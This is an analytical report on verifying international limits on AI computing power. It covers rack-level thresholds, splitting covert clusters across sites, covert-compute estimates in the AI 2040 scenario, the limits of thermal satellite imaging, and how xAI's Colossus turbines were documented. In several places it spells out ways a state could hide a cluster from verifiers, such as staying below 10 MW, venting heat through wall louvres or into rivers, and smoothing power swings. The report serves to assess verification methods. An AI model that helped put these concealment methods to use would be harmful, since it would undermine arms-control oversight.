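Some proposed agreements set limits far below anything a satellite could find. An agreement drafted by Aaron Scher and colleagues in November 2025 would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100s. Andrea Miotti and colleagues propose a licence above 10^17 operations a second and a ban above 10^19. Anthony Aguirre sets both limits ten times higher. Koopmanschap and Barten collect these numbers, which convert into NVL72 racks as follows if each limit refers to a chip's rated 16-bit speed:

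| Limit | What applies above it | NVL72 racks | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s (Scher and colleagues) | Monitoring | 0.09 | 13 kW |
| 10^17 a second (Miotti and colleagues) | Licence | 0.6 | 80 kW |
| 10^18 a second (Aguirre) | Licence | 6 | 0.8 MW |
| 10^19 a second (Miotti and colleagues) | Ban | 56 | 8 MW |
| 10^20 a second (Aguirre) | Ban | 560 | 80 MW |

Of the five limits, only Aguirre's ban is well above the satellite threshold. Miotti and colleagues' ban is just below it. The other three apply to sites that outsiders have almost no chance of recognising from their machinery.

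One NVL72 rack exceeds the 16-H100 limit more than eleven times over, but seven of its 72 GPUs would be enough to exceed it. So would one air-cooled B200 server, which equals about 18 H100s and draws 14.3 kW, about as much as five electric ovens. At this scale rack density is irrelevant to detection, because a violator can stay hidden with or without it.

A single rack could also do enough training to exceed proposed limits. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring training runs above 10^22 operations and banning those above 10^24. They would also ban post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 operations. At 40% of its rated speed, one NVL72 would reach 10^22 operations in about 39 hours, 10^23 in 16 days and 10^24 in a little over five months.

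To enforce limits this low, Scher and colleagues would move every AI chip into a monitored facility and track new chips from the factory, rather than rely on satellites. If tracking works, verifiers need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, because the hidden stock cannot grow afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible while a handful of companies make all the advanced chips and their memory. They add that a secret chip factory would be larger and easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

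That argument makes the first search very important. A state that expected the agreement could set chips aside before signing, and outsiders would have few ways to find them if the state kept them in small groups.

### Splitting a cluster over many sites

A violator who wants more than 10 MW of computing can still keep each site below the threshold by splitting the hardware across several sites. In Scher and Thiergart's scenario, 100,000 H100s are spread across 20 sites, with about 6 MW at each. With NVL72 racks, a 6 MW site would hold about 7,500 H100-equivalents, so 14 sites would be enough for the same total.

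More sites also mean more chances of discovery. Suppose that each site has a 2% chance of being found in a year, by a satellite or through an employee, and that these chances are independent. The chance that outsiders find at least one of N sites is then:

1 − 0.98^N

If each site independently has a 2% chance of being found in a given year, the chance that at least one is found that year is 33% for 20 sites and 91% for 120. Making every site a tenth as large requires ten times as many sites for the same total capacity, so the violator benefits only if the risk at each site falls by more than a factor of ten.

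The risk of detection by satellite could easily fall that much between 10 MW and 1 MW. The risk of detection through people probably falls more slowly. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer records, but each one still needs technicians, guards, deliveries and a power supply. The sites' chances of being found are also not really independent, because the same contractor may work at several sites, and inspectors who find one can question its staff about the others.

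Splitting a training run across sites also exposes traffic that a single site would keep inside the building, because the chips must exchange results during training. An intelligence agency that could not read encrypted traffic might still notice heavy, regular flows between supposed warehouses. Researchers are developing ways to train with less communication, which would weaken this clue. A violator running many copies of a finished model, instead of training a new one, would need hardly any traffic between sites.

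### The hidden compute in Plan A

Plan A, the policy recommended in *AI 2040*, has to deal with a much larger covert project. *AI 2040* is a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and check each other's data centers. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

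The scenario relies on ownership records before satellites. According to *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's summary (Hamamoto, 2026), companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare them first. Within a year, the two governments account for everyone who owns more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. That is 16 NVL72 racks drawing 2.2 MW, well below the size that satellites can reliably detect.

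They still cannot trace about 1% of sales to a final location, mainly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had retired the chips. Analysts later use satellite images to find half of these chips in data centers. To find the rest, both governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

Finding half of the missing chips by satellite is plausible if their owners put them in large, ordinary data centers, but doubtful if the owners expect a search and divide the chips among sites of a few megawatts.

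The project also estimates how much a deliberate effort could hide. A reader of the scenario cited a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents from its supplement on covert projects. One of the authors did not dispute the number, but replied that it does not yet account for detection. As the reader quoted it, the supplement gives an 80% chance that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence. This estimate assumes that the American side also carries out its policies competently.

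The numbers are consistent. The paper estimates the world total at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, which makes the range 200,000 to 2.8 million and the median about 0.75% of the total. The 0.001% threshold implies a total of about 280 million, presumably later that year, which would make the median 0.54%. Both shares fall within the range.

In the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) uses a higher figure. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario but speaks only for himself in the post, says the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The untraced 1.5% would be slightly above the top of the project's range.

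The project states its estimate in chips. The next table converts it into NVL72 racks at 145 kW each, including their share of the network, and into sites with 10 MW of IT power:

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | NVL72 racks | IT power | 10 MW sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range, 0.1% | 200,000 | 1,100 | 0.16 GW | 16 |
| Covert project in the scenario | 500,000 | 2,750 | 0.40 GW | 40 |
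| Median before detection | 1.5 million | 8,250 | 1.2 GW | 120 |
| High end of the range, 1.4% | 2.8 million | 15,400 | 2.2 GW | 223 |
| Alexander's 1.5% | 3 million | 16,500 | 2.4 GW | 239 |

The median cluster would need somewhat more power than OpenAI's Abilene site and would be very hard to hide in one place. If it were split across 120 sites, each would need a hall the size of a small supermarket, and together they would need more than 1,000 large coolant distribution units. A violator with only H100 servers would need 2.1 GW, or 213 sites.

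By 2029 the newest chips could make hiding a project easier. If computing per watt grew by a factor of 1.6 each year for three years, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need about 0.3 GW, or 29 sites. A project that depended on smuggled and retired chips would gain much less, because most of its hardware would be older.

Existing smuggling provides a rough check on these shares. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock, roughly twice the 1.4% at the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The two percentages measure different things, because a chip that evaded American export controls may sit in a data center that Chinese officials know about and could declare. The comparison still suggests that 1.4% is a low upper limit unless governments become much better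 at tracing chips before 2029.

### How small a site matters

The AI Futures Project can tolerate a large covert project because it expects the legal ones to be far larger. One author explains that computing power drives progress, and that half a million H100-equivalents would compete with roughly 100 million devoted to AI research elsewhere. The gap widens under Plan A. Hamamoto reports that the world total reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034 in the scenario, and 1.5 million would be 0.0025% of that. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that, by the project's calculations, a hidden effort would take more than a decade to achieve a decisive advantage.

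Critics dispute the assumption that computing power will remain the bottleneck. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that researchers will probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He says restrictions on giant data centers would then fail, and he wants governments to restrict the publication of AI research as well. If he is right, a verifier would have to find sites of a few racks, which no physical method can do reliably.

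Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, is open to stricter rules but worries that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader defends the plan by arguing that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing.

A third participant points out that secrecy would not keep an efficient method from governments. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the method, and both could probably run larger covert projects than any private group. Each would have to trust the other not to use it. The participant doubts that a shared fear of losing control of AI would be enough to stop them.

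The authors also expect detection to improve after the deal begins. One of them thinks outsiders would very likely find a project of half a million H100-equivalents eventually, but is less confident about this than about the rest of the argument. In the scenario, certainty by 2040 depends on lie detectors and on devices that can verify what a chip is doing without revealing private data. Neither would find a building by its heat or cooling equipment.

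As another reader observed, a covert cluster of 100,000 GPUs would give little advantage under Plan A, which expands the world's AI hardware, but might give a large one under an agreement that dismantled most of it. In NVL72 racks, 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 80 MW, which a violator could split among eight sites at the satellite threshold or 80 sites of 1 MW.

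## Infrared images of operating data centers

Work on verification tends to treat infrared imaging as a promising or even highly feasible way to find hidden sites, and Wasil et al. and Baker et al. both list it. Two recent cases help test that view. A satellite company released a thermal image of a very large bitcoin mine, and researchers disagreed over whether satellite data show data centers warming the land around them.

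### What a thermal satellite records

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and gives off more as it warms. A thermal satellite measures this radiation, and analysts convert it into a temperature. This is the temperature of whatever surface is in the satellite's direct view, such as a roof, a treetop or the casing of a chiller.

Thermal satellites use wavelengths that pass easily through clear air so that they record the ground instead of the atmosphere. Hot exhaust air is therefore almost invisible to them. The plume from a cooling tower is easier to detect because its water droplets emit infrared, but the image then shows the top of the plume, which has already mixed with cooler air, rather than the equipment underneath.

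Nearly all of a data center's heat leaves in that air or vapour. At ordinary outdoor temperatures, a surface radiates about 6 watts more per square metre for each degree it warms. If a 10 MW site has 250 square metres of cooling machinery running 10 °C above its surroundings, the machinery radiates an extra 15 kW (250 × 10 × 6 W), or 0.15% of the site's heat.

The roof usually adds little to the heat visible in an infrared image. If a hall is 20 °C warmer than the night air and its insulated roof lets through 0.3 watts per square metre for each degree of difference, the roof receives 6 watts per square metre from inside, which warms its outer surface by about half a degree. An unpainted metal machine can look colder than it is, because bare metal radiates weakly and reflects the cold sky.

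Sunlight makes daytime images harder to interpret. Landsat 8, an American satellite with free images, crosses the equator at about 10 a.m. local solar time, according to *From physical surfaces to human-centric heat stress* (2026). By then the sun has been heating roofs and car parks for hours. Night images avoid this problem. *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026) adds that surface and air temperatures are more closely related at night, so a warm surface is a better sign of warm air.

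Pixel size matters even more, because each pixel records one average temperature. SatVu, a British company, produced images with pixels 3.5 metres across. Landsat's thermal pixels are about 100 metres across, so each covers as much ground as about 800 of SatVu's.

### The bitcoin mine at Rockdale

In December 2025 SatVu released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company did not name the mine, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms runs one there that consumes 700 MW, about as much as 300,000 homes.

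According to SatVu, the image shows distinct heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and shows which parts of the site are active. This is plausible because the machines are larger than a pixel, and a transformer typically turns around half a percent of the power passing through it into heat, which warms its metal tank. At a 10 MW site, that would be about 50 kW from a machine a few metres across. An operator who hid the chillers would therefore have to hide the transformers too.

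SatVu sells such images, and some of its claims go further than the Rockdale picture supports. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), which is aimed at investors, SatVu offers to detect when a data center starts operating and to check whether an owner's stated capacity matches its thermal activity. Detecting a start needs images from before and after. Checking capacity is harder, because two chillers with equally warm surfaces can remove different amounts of heat if their fans run at different speeds. SatVu gives no temperatures for Rockdale and no comparison with the mine's metered power.

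SatVu also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", although clouds block thermal infrared. Space.com reports that SatVu most likely took the image in 2023, before its HotSat-1 satellite failed that December, and that it planned to launch a replacement in 2026. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the company's claim that a future constellation could photograph a site up to 20 times a day.

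The Rockdale image is good evidence that a sharp thermal camera can show which equipment is running at a very large, known site, but weak evidence that it could find a covert AI cluster, which might be a seventieth of the size. Rockdale is also a bitcoin mine, and a heat image can't distinguish mining from AI training.

### Do data centers warm the land around them?

If data centers warmed the ground for kilometres in every direction, a verifier could find them without sharp images. Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, claim that they do. The researchers used surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024 recorded by MODIS, a NASA instrument, on a grid of 500-metre pixels. They selected 8,472 data centers outside dense cities, removed seasonal effects and outliers, and calculated:

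temperature change = temperature in the opening month − average of the preceding months

Compared with the previous five years, the average rise was 2.07 °C, and rises at individual sites ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The researchers report an average rise of 1 °C as far as 4.5 km from the sites and some warming out to 10 km.

Their method does not separate the heat of the computers from the effect of constructing a building. The blogger Andy Masley points out that 25,000 square metres of roof and tarmac, if 20 °C hotter than grass, would raise the average temperature of a 500-metre pixel by 2 °C even without computers. In IO+'s *AI data centers as a source of local warming* (2026), David Smeulders, a professor of energy technology, said that the study looked scientifically robust, but he too questioned whether computing or the replacement of vegetation caused the warming.

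The heat balance is a stronger objection. Masley estimates that an outdoor surface loses at least 10 watts per square metre for each degree it warms. A circle with a radius of 4.5 km covers about 64 square kilometres, so keeping it 1 °C warmer would take at least 640 MW, even if all the heat went into the ground. Few of the sites can have been near that size, since Pilz and Heim estimate that most data centers are below 10 MW. On the same assumptions, a 10 MW site would warm the circle by less than 0.02 °C.

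Masley admits that he cannot explain why the temperature jumps when the data centers open, since construction should raise it gradually. He suspects that the database's opening dates are unreliable. Whatever the cause, the sites do not produce enough heat to raise the temperature that much over such a large area.

*New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) describes a later study near Tokyo that compared data centers with control sites, which Marinoni and colleagues had not done. The study, led by Jiawei Jing and published in *Environmental Research Letters*, used 13 years of thermal images covering twelve data centers built between 2011 and 2025. By day, the ground at a new data center became 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler, because its roof reflected more sunlight than the fields it replaced. At night, when waste heat should be easiest to detect, the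 change directly over the facilities was negligible, and warming across the whole cluster stayed below 0.3 °C.

HeadTopics' *New Study Debunks Data Center Heat Island Theory Amid AI Expansion Debate*, a weaker and partisan source, says the daytime result came from Landsat and the strongest analysis covered one building. It reports no statistically significant warming at that building in the middle of the night. It puts the cluster's warming at about 0.20 °C, mostly early in the night, when roofs and roads were still releasing heat from the day.

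The Tokyo results also count against part of Masley's explanation, since he expected new buildings to be hotter than grass by day. Roofing material can evidently raise or lower the reading. The tests in other climates matter most for a verifier, because night-time warming there began during construction, before anyone had installed servers, and resembled the warming from warehouses. An analyst who searched coarse thermal images for new warm spots would therefore find ordinary building projects.

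Jing works for the Makuhari Development Corporation, so an independent repeat of the study would be useful. However, the study's energy calculation agrees with the rough one above. It found that the claimed regional warming would take 6 to 43 times more heat than the facilities can release.

Researchers at Arizona State University measured air temperatures around two data center sites near Phoenix, using sensors mounted on cars, and found warming. The university's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports air up to 4 °F (2.2 °C) warmer downwind, and HotHardware's *Forget Climate Change* gives average increases of 0.7 to 0.9 °C, with warming that reached about 500 metres downwind. This is compatible with the Tokyo result, because air can warm without heating the ground much. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) also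 found that surface and air temperatures had different hot spots in Paris.

An inspector could use the same technique near a suspected site, but a small cluster would be hard to detect. HotHardware reports that one such facility can release more heat than 40,000 households use in electricity, which is about 93 MW at the ratio given for Rockdale. If the warming is proportional to the heat released, a 10 MW site would warm the air downwind by less than 0.1 °C on average.

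### A 10 MW site, pixel by pixel

A pixel's temperature is roughly the average of the surfaces inside it. A small group of warm machines therefore raises the reading by:

rise in pixel = (machine area ÷ pixel area) × machine temperature above surroundings

Suppose ten air-cooled chillers remove the 10 MW. Each measures about 10 by 2.5 metres, so together they cover about 250 square metres. Suppose too that on a clear night their upper surfaces are 10 °C warmer than the ground and roofs around them. HotHardware reports that the exhaust air at the Arizona sites was 8 to 14 °C warmer than the surrounding air, so 10 °C is a reasonable guess for the surfaces it blows over.

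In one Landsat pixel, the rise is 250 ÷ 10,000 × 10, or 0.25 °C. If the chillers stand where four pixels meet, each pixel warms by about 0.06 °C. ECOSTRESS, an instrument on the International Space Station with 70-metre pixels, would record a rise of 0.5 °C at best, and MODIS about 0.01 °C.

*HeatMat* (2026), a paper on simulating urban heat, puts the accuracy of Landsat's temperatures at about 3 °C. Comparisons within one image are more reliable, but neighbouring surfaces can easily differ by several degrees. The daytime effect of the Tokyo roofs was about eight times the 0.25 °C signal. Raising the temperature of a Landsat pixel by 3 °C would take 3,000 square metres of chillers within that pixel, enough to cool about 120 MW.

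Analysts can average many images to find a weaker signal. If readings vary randomly by 1 °C from one image to the next, 64 clear images reduce the uncertainty to about 0.125 °C, half the signal. Landsat 8 passes a given place every 16 days, and if clouds spoil half the images, collecting 64 takes more than five years. Averaging might work for a known building with a known opening date, which is how Jing's team could measure changes of a few tenths of a degree. It is too slow for a verifier looking for a cluster that could finish a large training run in a month.

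In SatVu's images, by contrast, the chillers cover about 41 pixels, or 500 square metres, including the space between machines for air to circulate. About half of each pixel is machinery, so the group appears about 5 °C warmer than its surroundings. An analyst should be able to see it on a cool roof if the camera can distinguish temperatures a degree or two apart. Even a single 1 MW chiller would make about four pixels appear warmer by the same amount.

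### Warm water makes a brighter target

The type of outdoor cooling equipment affects both the temperature of the machines and the area they cover. The comparison below assumes a mild night and 10 MW of heat, and is not based on measured surface temperatures.

The estimate of 10 °C applies to air-cooled chillers. Dry coolers can be hotter. With Nvidia's 45 °C coolant, the building's water reaches the dry coolers at about 50 °C, far hotter than the night air, so an operator can save power by slowing the fans and letting the exhaust air get hotter. A rise of 20 °C at the coolers' surfaces is plausible.

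A cooling tower has a weaker signal because it removes most of its heat by evaporation. Nvidia's figures imply that a 10 MW site would use 270 cubic metres of water a day, which would carry away about 7.5 MW if it all evaporated. The exhaust may be only about 5 °C warmer than the surrounding air, and on a hot, dry afternoon it can be cooler. The tower is also small. At Google's Omaha site, one 5.5-metre fan corresponds to about 15 MW, so 50 square metres is a generous allowance for 10 MW.

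| Equipment | Assumed surface rise | Machine area | In SatVu pixels | In one Landsat pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry coolers with warm water | 20 °C | 250 m² | About 40, each 10 °C warmer | 0.5 °C |
| Air-cooled chillers | 10 °C | 250 m² | About 40, each 5 °C warmer | 0.25 °C |
| Cooling tower | 5 °C | 50 m² | About 4, each 5 °C warmer | 0.03 °C |

Liquid cooling therefore strengthens the infrared signal when the operator uses it to run dry coolers on warm water. If the same racks depend on chillers or a cooling tower, the outdoor equipment looks much like that of an air-cooled hall. Rack density itself makes no difference, because an operator can run warm water through less dense racks too.

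Air cooling could be harder to detect from above if the operator blows the hot air out through louvres in the walls, because the openings face sideways and there are no warm machines on the roof. A drone could photograph the louvres at an angle, as one did with the hot roof vents on Meta's tents, but it would have to be near the building. A violator worried about thermal satellites therefore has another reason to choose air-cooled B200 servers.

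A violator with dry coolers could also install twice as many and run them at half the temperature rise. This would halve the contrast in a sharp image but leave the Landsat signal unchanged, since twice the area offsets half the rise. A raised canopy could block the view from above if it left enough room for the air to escape.

Sending the heat into a river hides it better. Once mixed in, 10 MW of heat would warm a river carrying 100 cubic metres of water a second by only 0.02 °C, although the outlet pipe might be visible as a small warm patch. Sending the heat into groundwater could hide even that patch.

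### Finding a site and confirming one

These results support the verification literature's optimism about infrared only where a verifier already knows where to look. Free satellite images are too coarse for a 10 MW site, and sharper ones cover little ground. Each SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometres, so imaging all of China once would take about 600,000 scenes.

A national search would also produce many false alarms. In the earlier example of 100,000 commercial buildings, about 3,000 had central chillers and ten contained covert clusters. A thermal image taken at 3 a.m. could rule out offices whose chillers were off. If a third of the 3,000 buildings kept theirs running, as hospitals and some factories do, inspectors would still have to check about 1,000 buildings that had no cluster. Machines that run much hotter, such as the gas turbines imaged in Memphis, are easier to pick out in thermal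 images.

Infrared is more useful for checking a short list of suspected sites. It works at night, when analysts cannot look for coloured smudges on spinning fans, and it can show whether a supposedly idle building is running. Repeated images could also expose a warehouse whose cooling system runs equally hard every winter night. Governments may have satellites that take sharper thermal images than SatVu's, but it is unknown how well they can find small data centers.

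Timing limits all of these uses, because a cluster gives off no heat until its operator switches it on. A 10 MW cluster might need a month for a large training run, and Landsat 8 would provide about one clear image in that time.

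## xAI's Colossus: power supply as a sign

A cluster's heat comes from energy supplied as electricity or fuel, so outsiders can look for that supply as well as the heat. The best-documented case is the Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now owned by SpaceX and called SpaceXAI in some sources). xAI began operating Colossus in June 2024, before the local utility could supply enough power, and ran it largely on gas turbines. Lawyers, journalists and residents spent the next two years working out how many turbines xAI had and how many were running.

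### Counting turbines in Memphis

The site's first grid connection was small. In July 2024 the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published a satellite image marked with an existing 8 MW substation and the location of a future 150 MW one. Environmental groups then arranged a flight over the site, and photographs from 31 March 2025 showed 35 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* gives their combined capacity as 422 MW, or about 12 MW each. That total is nearly the capacity of a utility's gas plant in nearby Brownsville.

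The photographs could not show how many turbines were running. Local officials said 15 were, but thermal images from April showed nearly all 35 giving off heat, according to the NAACP's *Elon Musk’s xAI threatened with lawsuit over air pollution* (2025). The Guardian's count was 33, according to Willison (2025), a software developer's blog. The images are much better evidence than the officials' statement, because a gas turbine's exhaust leaves at roughly 500 °C, which makes a running machine easy to tell from a cold one.

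However, a turbine's heat does not show how much power it is producing. At 12 MW each, 33 turbines could supply about 400 MW. In May the utility said xAI was receiving 150 MW from the grid and had requested another 150 MW. If the site needed roughly 300 MW, an analyst who multiplied the number of hot turbines by their rated capacity would have overestimated the site's consumption by about a third.

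Permits were at first little help in detecting xAI's turbines. The company had none listing them, because its environmental consultant argued that temporary equipment could stay for up to 364 days without a permit. The county approved 15 turbines in July 2025, while thermal images from 1 July showed 24 on site, according to Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*.

By then xAI was replacing turbines with grid power. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) reported that the new substation was supplying 150 MW by 1 May, with another 150 MW available from Tesla Megapacks, batteries the size of shipping containers. About half of the operating turbines would stay until a second new substation opened that autumn. But according to the NAACP, satellite images showed that xAI had removed some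 smaller turbines and installed three larger ones.

A satellite image from 19 October 2025 showed 12 turbines remaining. Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway* lists their capacity as about 16 MW each, or 192 MW in total. Since March, the number of turbines had fallen by two-thirds, but total capacity by only a little over half. To estimate capacity, an analyst therefore needs to identify each turbine's model as well as count the turbines.

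### How the images compared with public statements

In its study of Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists compared the October image mainly with permits and the utility's statements, and found that they broadly agreed. By contrast, the study found that a company had announced progress at Ajman too early.

The image shows three substations. The study used the known planned capacity of the northwestern one, 150 MW, to infer a similar capacity for the southeastern one, which covered about the same area. The utility's figures were 142 MW and 150 MW. This is a weaker test than it appears, because the utility had announced both figures five months before the satellite took the image. The method also needs a nearby substation of known capacity for comparison, which a verifier might not have at a secret site.

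Epoch AI's model gave a looser estimate from the cooling equipment, about 200 to 500 MW. That range includes the published expectation of 300 MW, but it would also fit a site two-thirds larger. Colossus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, so analysts had to identify and count two types of machine.

The author also concluded that xAI was complying with its permit, since 12 turbines were visible and the limit was 15. That was correct for the number on site that day, but the study is less reliable on the permit's history. It says that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. The study's date is probably wrong, because the Southern Environmental Law Center says the company was operating without any permit in the spring of 2025, and Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* dates the permit to July 2025.

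Turbines are easier to recognise than backup generators, which look like plain boxes. Turbines have round exhaust stacks and square air-inlet filters, and usually stand in rows facing the same way.

### Colossus 2 and the turbines across the state line

xAI built its second data center, Colossus 2, in the Whitehaven area of Memphis but put most of its generators in Southaven, Mississippi, on land it had bought from the power company Duke Energy. An analyst who looked for generators only beside the data center could have missed its main power supply.

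In an entry quoted by 404 Media, Epoch AI noted that the battery facility looked complete and the turbines looked connected. It inferred from this and Musk's earlier posts that 110,000 GB200 chips were operating. That many chips would fill about 1,530 NVL72 racks and draw about 220 MW, including their share of the network. The images were evidence of when the site started, but they could not have shown how many chips it had.

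Mississippi's environmental regulator decided in July 2025 that the turbines needed no air permit because they would stay on trailers and were therefore "mobile". According to a legal complaint described in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, xAI installed turbines between August and December, and there were at least 27 by April 2026, with a capacity of at least 495 MW.

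A Floodlight journalist flew a thermal drone over Southaven in late January 2026, launching it from a property across the street. The images showed 15 of the 27 turbines running, while public records showed that xAI had used 18 since November. Both counts can be right, because a thermal image shows only the turbines running at that moment and so gives a minimum for the number a site uses. In PBS's *We Saw What AI Data Centers Don't Want You to See*, the same journalist found only one of ten turbines running at OpenAI's Abilene site.

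Documents then revealed many more turbines than xAI had acknowledged. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit* summarises a WIRED report that the company had added 19 in two months, based on emails between the regulator and xAI's consultants. In July 2026 Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* used similar emails to count 59 turbines for Colossus 2, about twice the 27 that xAI had acknowledged in January. Reuters placed 57 of the 59 in Southaven but could not locate the other two. The regulator's count in Southaven reached 69 that month, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

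The turbines stood in the open, so a current satellite image could have shown most of them. But somebody would have had to buy the image, count the turbines and publish the result. The journalists found it easier to get the numbers from the regulator's files, even though xAI had no permit for the turbines.

Regulators could also miss activity at a site they were already watching. They learned in July 2026 that xAI had begun construction on about 30 acres in Southaven without the required water permits, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. Work at one property appeared to have started around the beginning of that year.

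xAI has since agreed to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027. It had removed 11 by the end of August, as Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*, reports. A permanent plant of 41 turbines with a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts will replace them. On 30 October 2026 a federal judge rejected the argument that the temporary turbines were mobile, and a month later the federal government asked to appeal against her refusal to dismiss the case.

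Colossus is strong evidence that outsiders can document the power supply of a huge site in an open country, but much weaker evidence that they could do the same for a covert cluster. The investigators relied on public records, a utility that published its plans and neighbours who let them launch drones. A state hiding a cluster could deny them all three, and its site might draw only 10 MW.

### Power plant or grid connection

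Generating electricity on site avoids a large electricity bill and keeps the load out of the grid operator's data, but it requires turbines or engines, a steady supply of fuel and somewhere for the exhaust to go. If the fuel is natural gas, the site will probably have an account with a gas company instead of an electricity company. A covert operator could avoid both accounts by building inside an existing power plant, where generators and hot exhaust are normal.

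On-site generation also increases the heat a site releases. A small gas turbine converts roughly 35% of its fuel's energy into electricity, and most of the rest leaves in the exhaust. A 10 MW site would need about 29 MW of fuel, so it would release 10 MW of heat from the data center and about 19 MW from the turbine.

The table gives rough requirements for sites with 10 MW and 100 MW of facility power. The turbine sizes come from xAI's two sites, and the other rows use typical engineering values. The counts exclude spares, though most operators would want at least one extra generator.

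| What the site needs | 10 MW | 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines of 12 MW, the Memphis average | 1 | 9 |
| Or gas turbines of 35 MW, as in Southaven | 1 | 3 |
| Natural gas per day | 70,000 m³ | 700,000 m³ |
| Or diesel for engines, in 30,000-litre tankers per day | 2 | 20 |
| Extra heat from gas turbines | 19 MW | 190 MW |
| Batteries able to carry the full load, at 2 MW per container | 5 | 50 |
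| Or a grid connection | Often an existing substation | Usually a new substation |

A single turbine would not stand out on many industrial estates, because factories, hospitals and universities also use them to produce electricity and heat, but a row of nine would look like a power station. Diesel engines for a 10 MW site would be easy to buy, but the two tankers of fuel they would need each day would be hard to explain at a supposed warehouse.

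Buying turbines also leaves records. The Vanguard USA cites an Oak Ridge report that buyers wait more than five years for some large models, and suppliers would probably remember an unusual order for such scarce equipment. But operators could instead use converted aircraft engines. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* describes a Missouri company that turns unused ones into generators of up to 50 MW each, so one would be more than enough for a 10 MW site.

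Turbines are also loud. Residents of Southaven are suing over what they call "inescapable and pervasive" noise, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026). Soundproofing can reduce the noise, but neighbours may still notice a generator that runs every night, even if they never see it.

A grid connection is quieter and, for a small site, much less visible. Colossus took its first 8 MW from an existing substation next door. A covert cluster of about 8 MW could do the same with only a few transformers beside the building. At 100 MW, the operator would usually need its own substation and high-voltage lines leading to it, and satellites can photograph both.

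For either connection, the utility would have a contract, engineering drawings and meter readings showing 10 MW in use day and night. Those records could be decisive for an inspector with access, but a government hiding the cluster could order the utility to withhold or falsify them. Foreign analysts with only national electricity totals could not notice 10 MW.

### The rhythm of a training run

Many industries consume power steadily, but a large training run also produces rapid power swings that few other loads share. In synchronised training, thousands of chips must exchange results before any can start the next step. The chips use much more power while computing than while waiting for data, and they all wait at the same time, so the cluster's consumption rises and falls, often every second or every few seconds.

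Meta trained its AI model Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, and its 2024 paper on the model reports that the data center's power consumption could change almost instantly by tens of megawatts when all the chips paused or resumed together. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, warns that such swings could damage grid equipment if they matched a frequency at which generators or power lines naturally oscillate. *EasyRider* (2026) and *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) address ways to smooth the swings.

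The power supplies in Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 contain capacitors, which store a small electric charge. They charge while the chips are waiting and discharge while the chips are computing, so the rack draws a more even current from the building. Nvidia says the system's power-smoothing features can cut peak demand on the grid by up to 30%.

The capacitors can cover only short swings. Nvidia gives their storage as 65 joules per GPU, or about 4.7 kilojoules for the rack. Suppose the rack's consumption alternates between 66 and 132 kW. To hold its supply at the average of 99 kW, the capacitors must absorb or provide 33 kW:

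4.7 kJ ÷ 33 kW = 0.14 seconds

For longer swings, Nvidia's controls limit how quickly the chips' power use rises. They can also run useless calculations on idle chips so that power use falls gradually when a job stops. An operator could add larger batteries for the building, such as those at Colossus, although the Chamber says xAI's are there to protect against outages and reduce demand at peak times.

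An ordinary commercial meter outside the site would not detect the rhythm, because it records average use over 15 minutes or an hour, which may include hundreds of training steps. A utility could install a fast recorder on the line that supplies the site, but it would have to suspect the customer first. A strong repeating pattern in the recording would be good evidence of synchronised computing.

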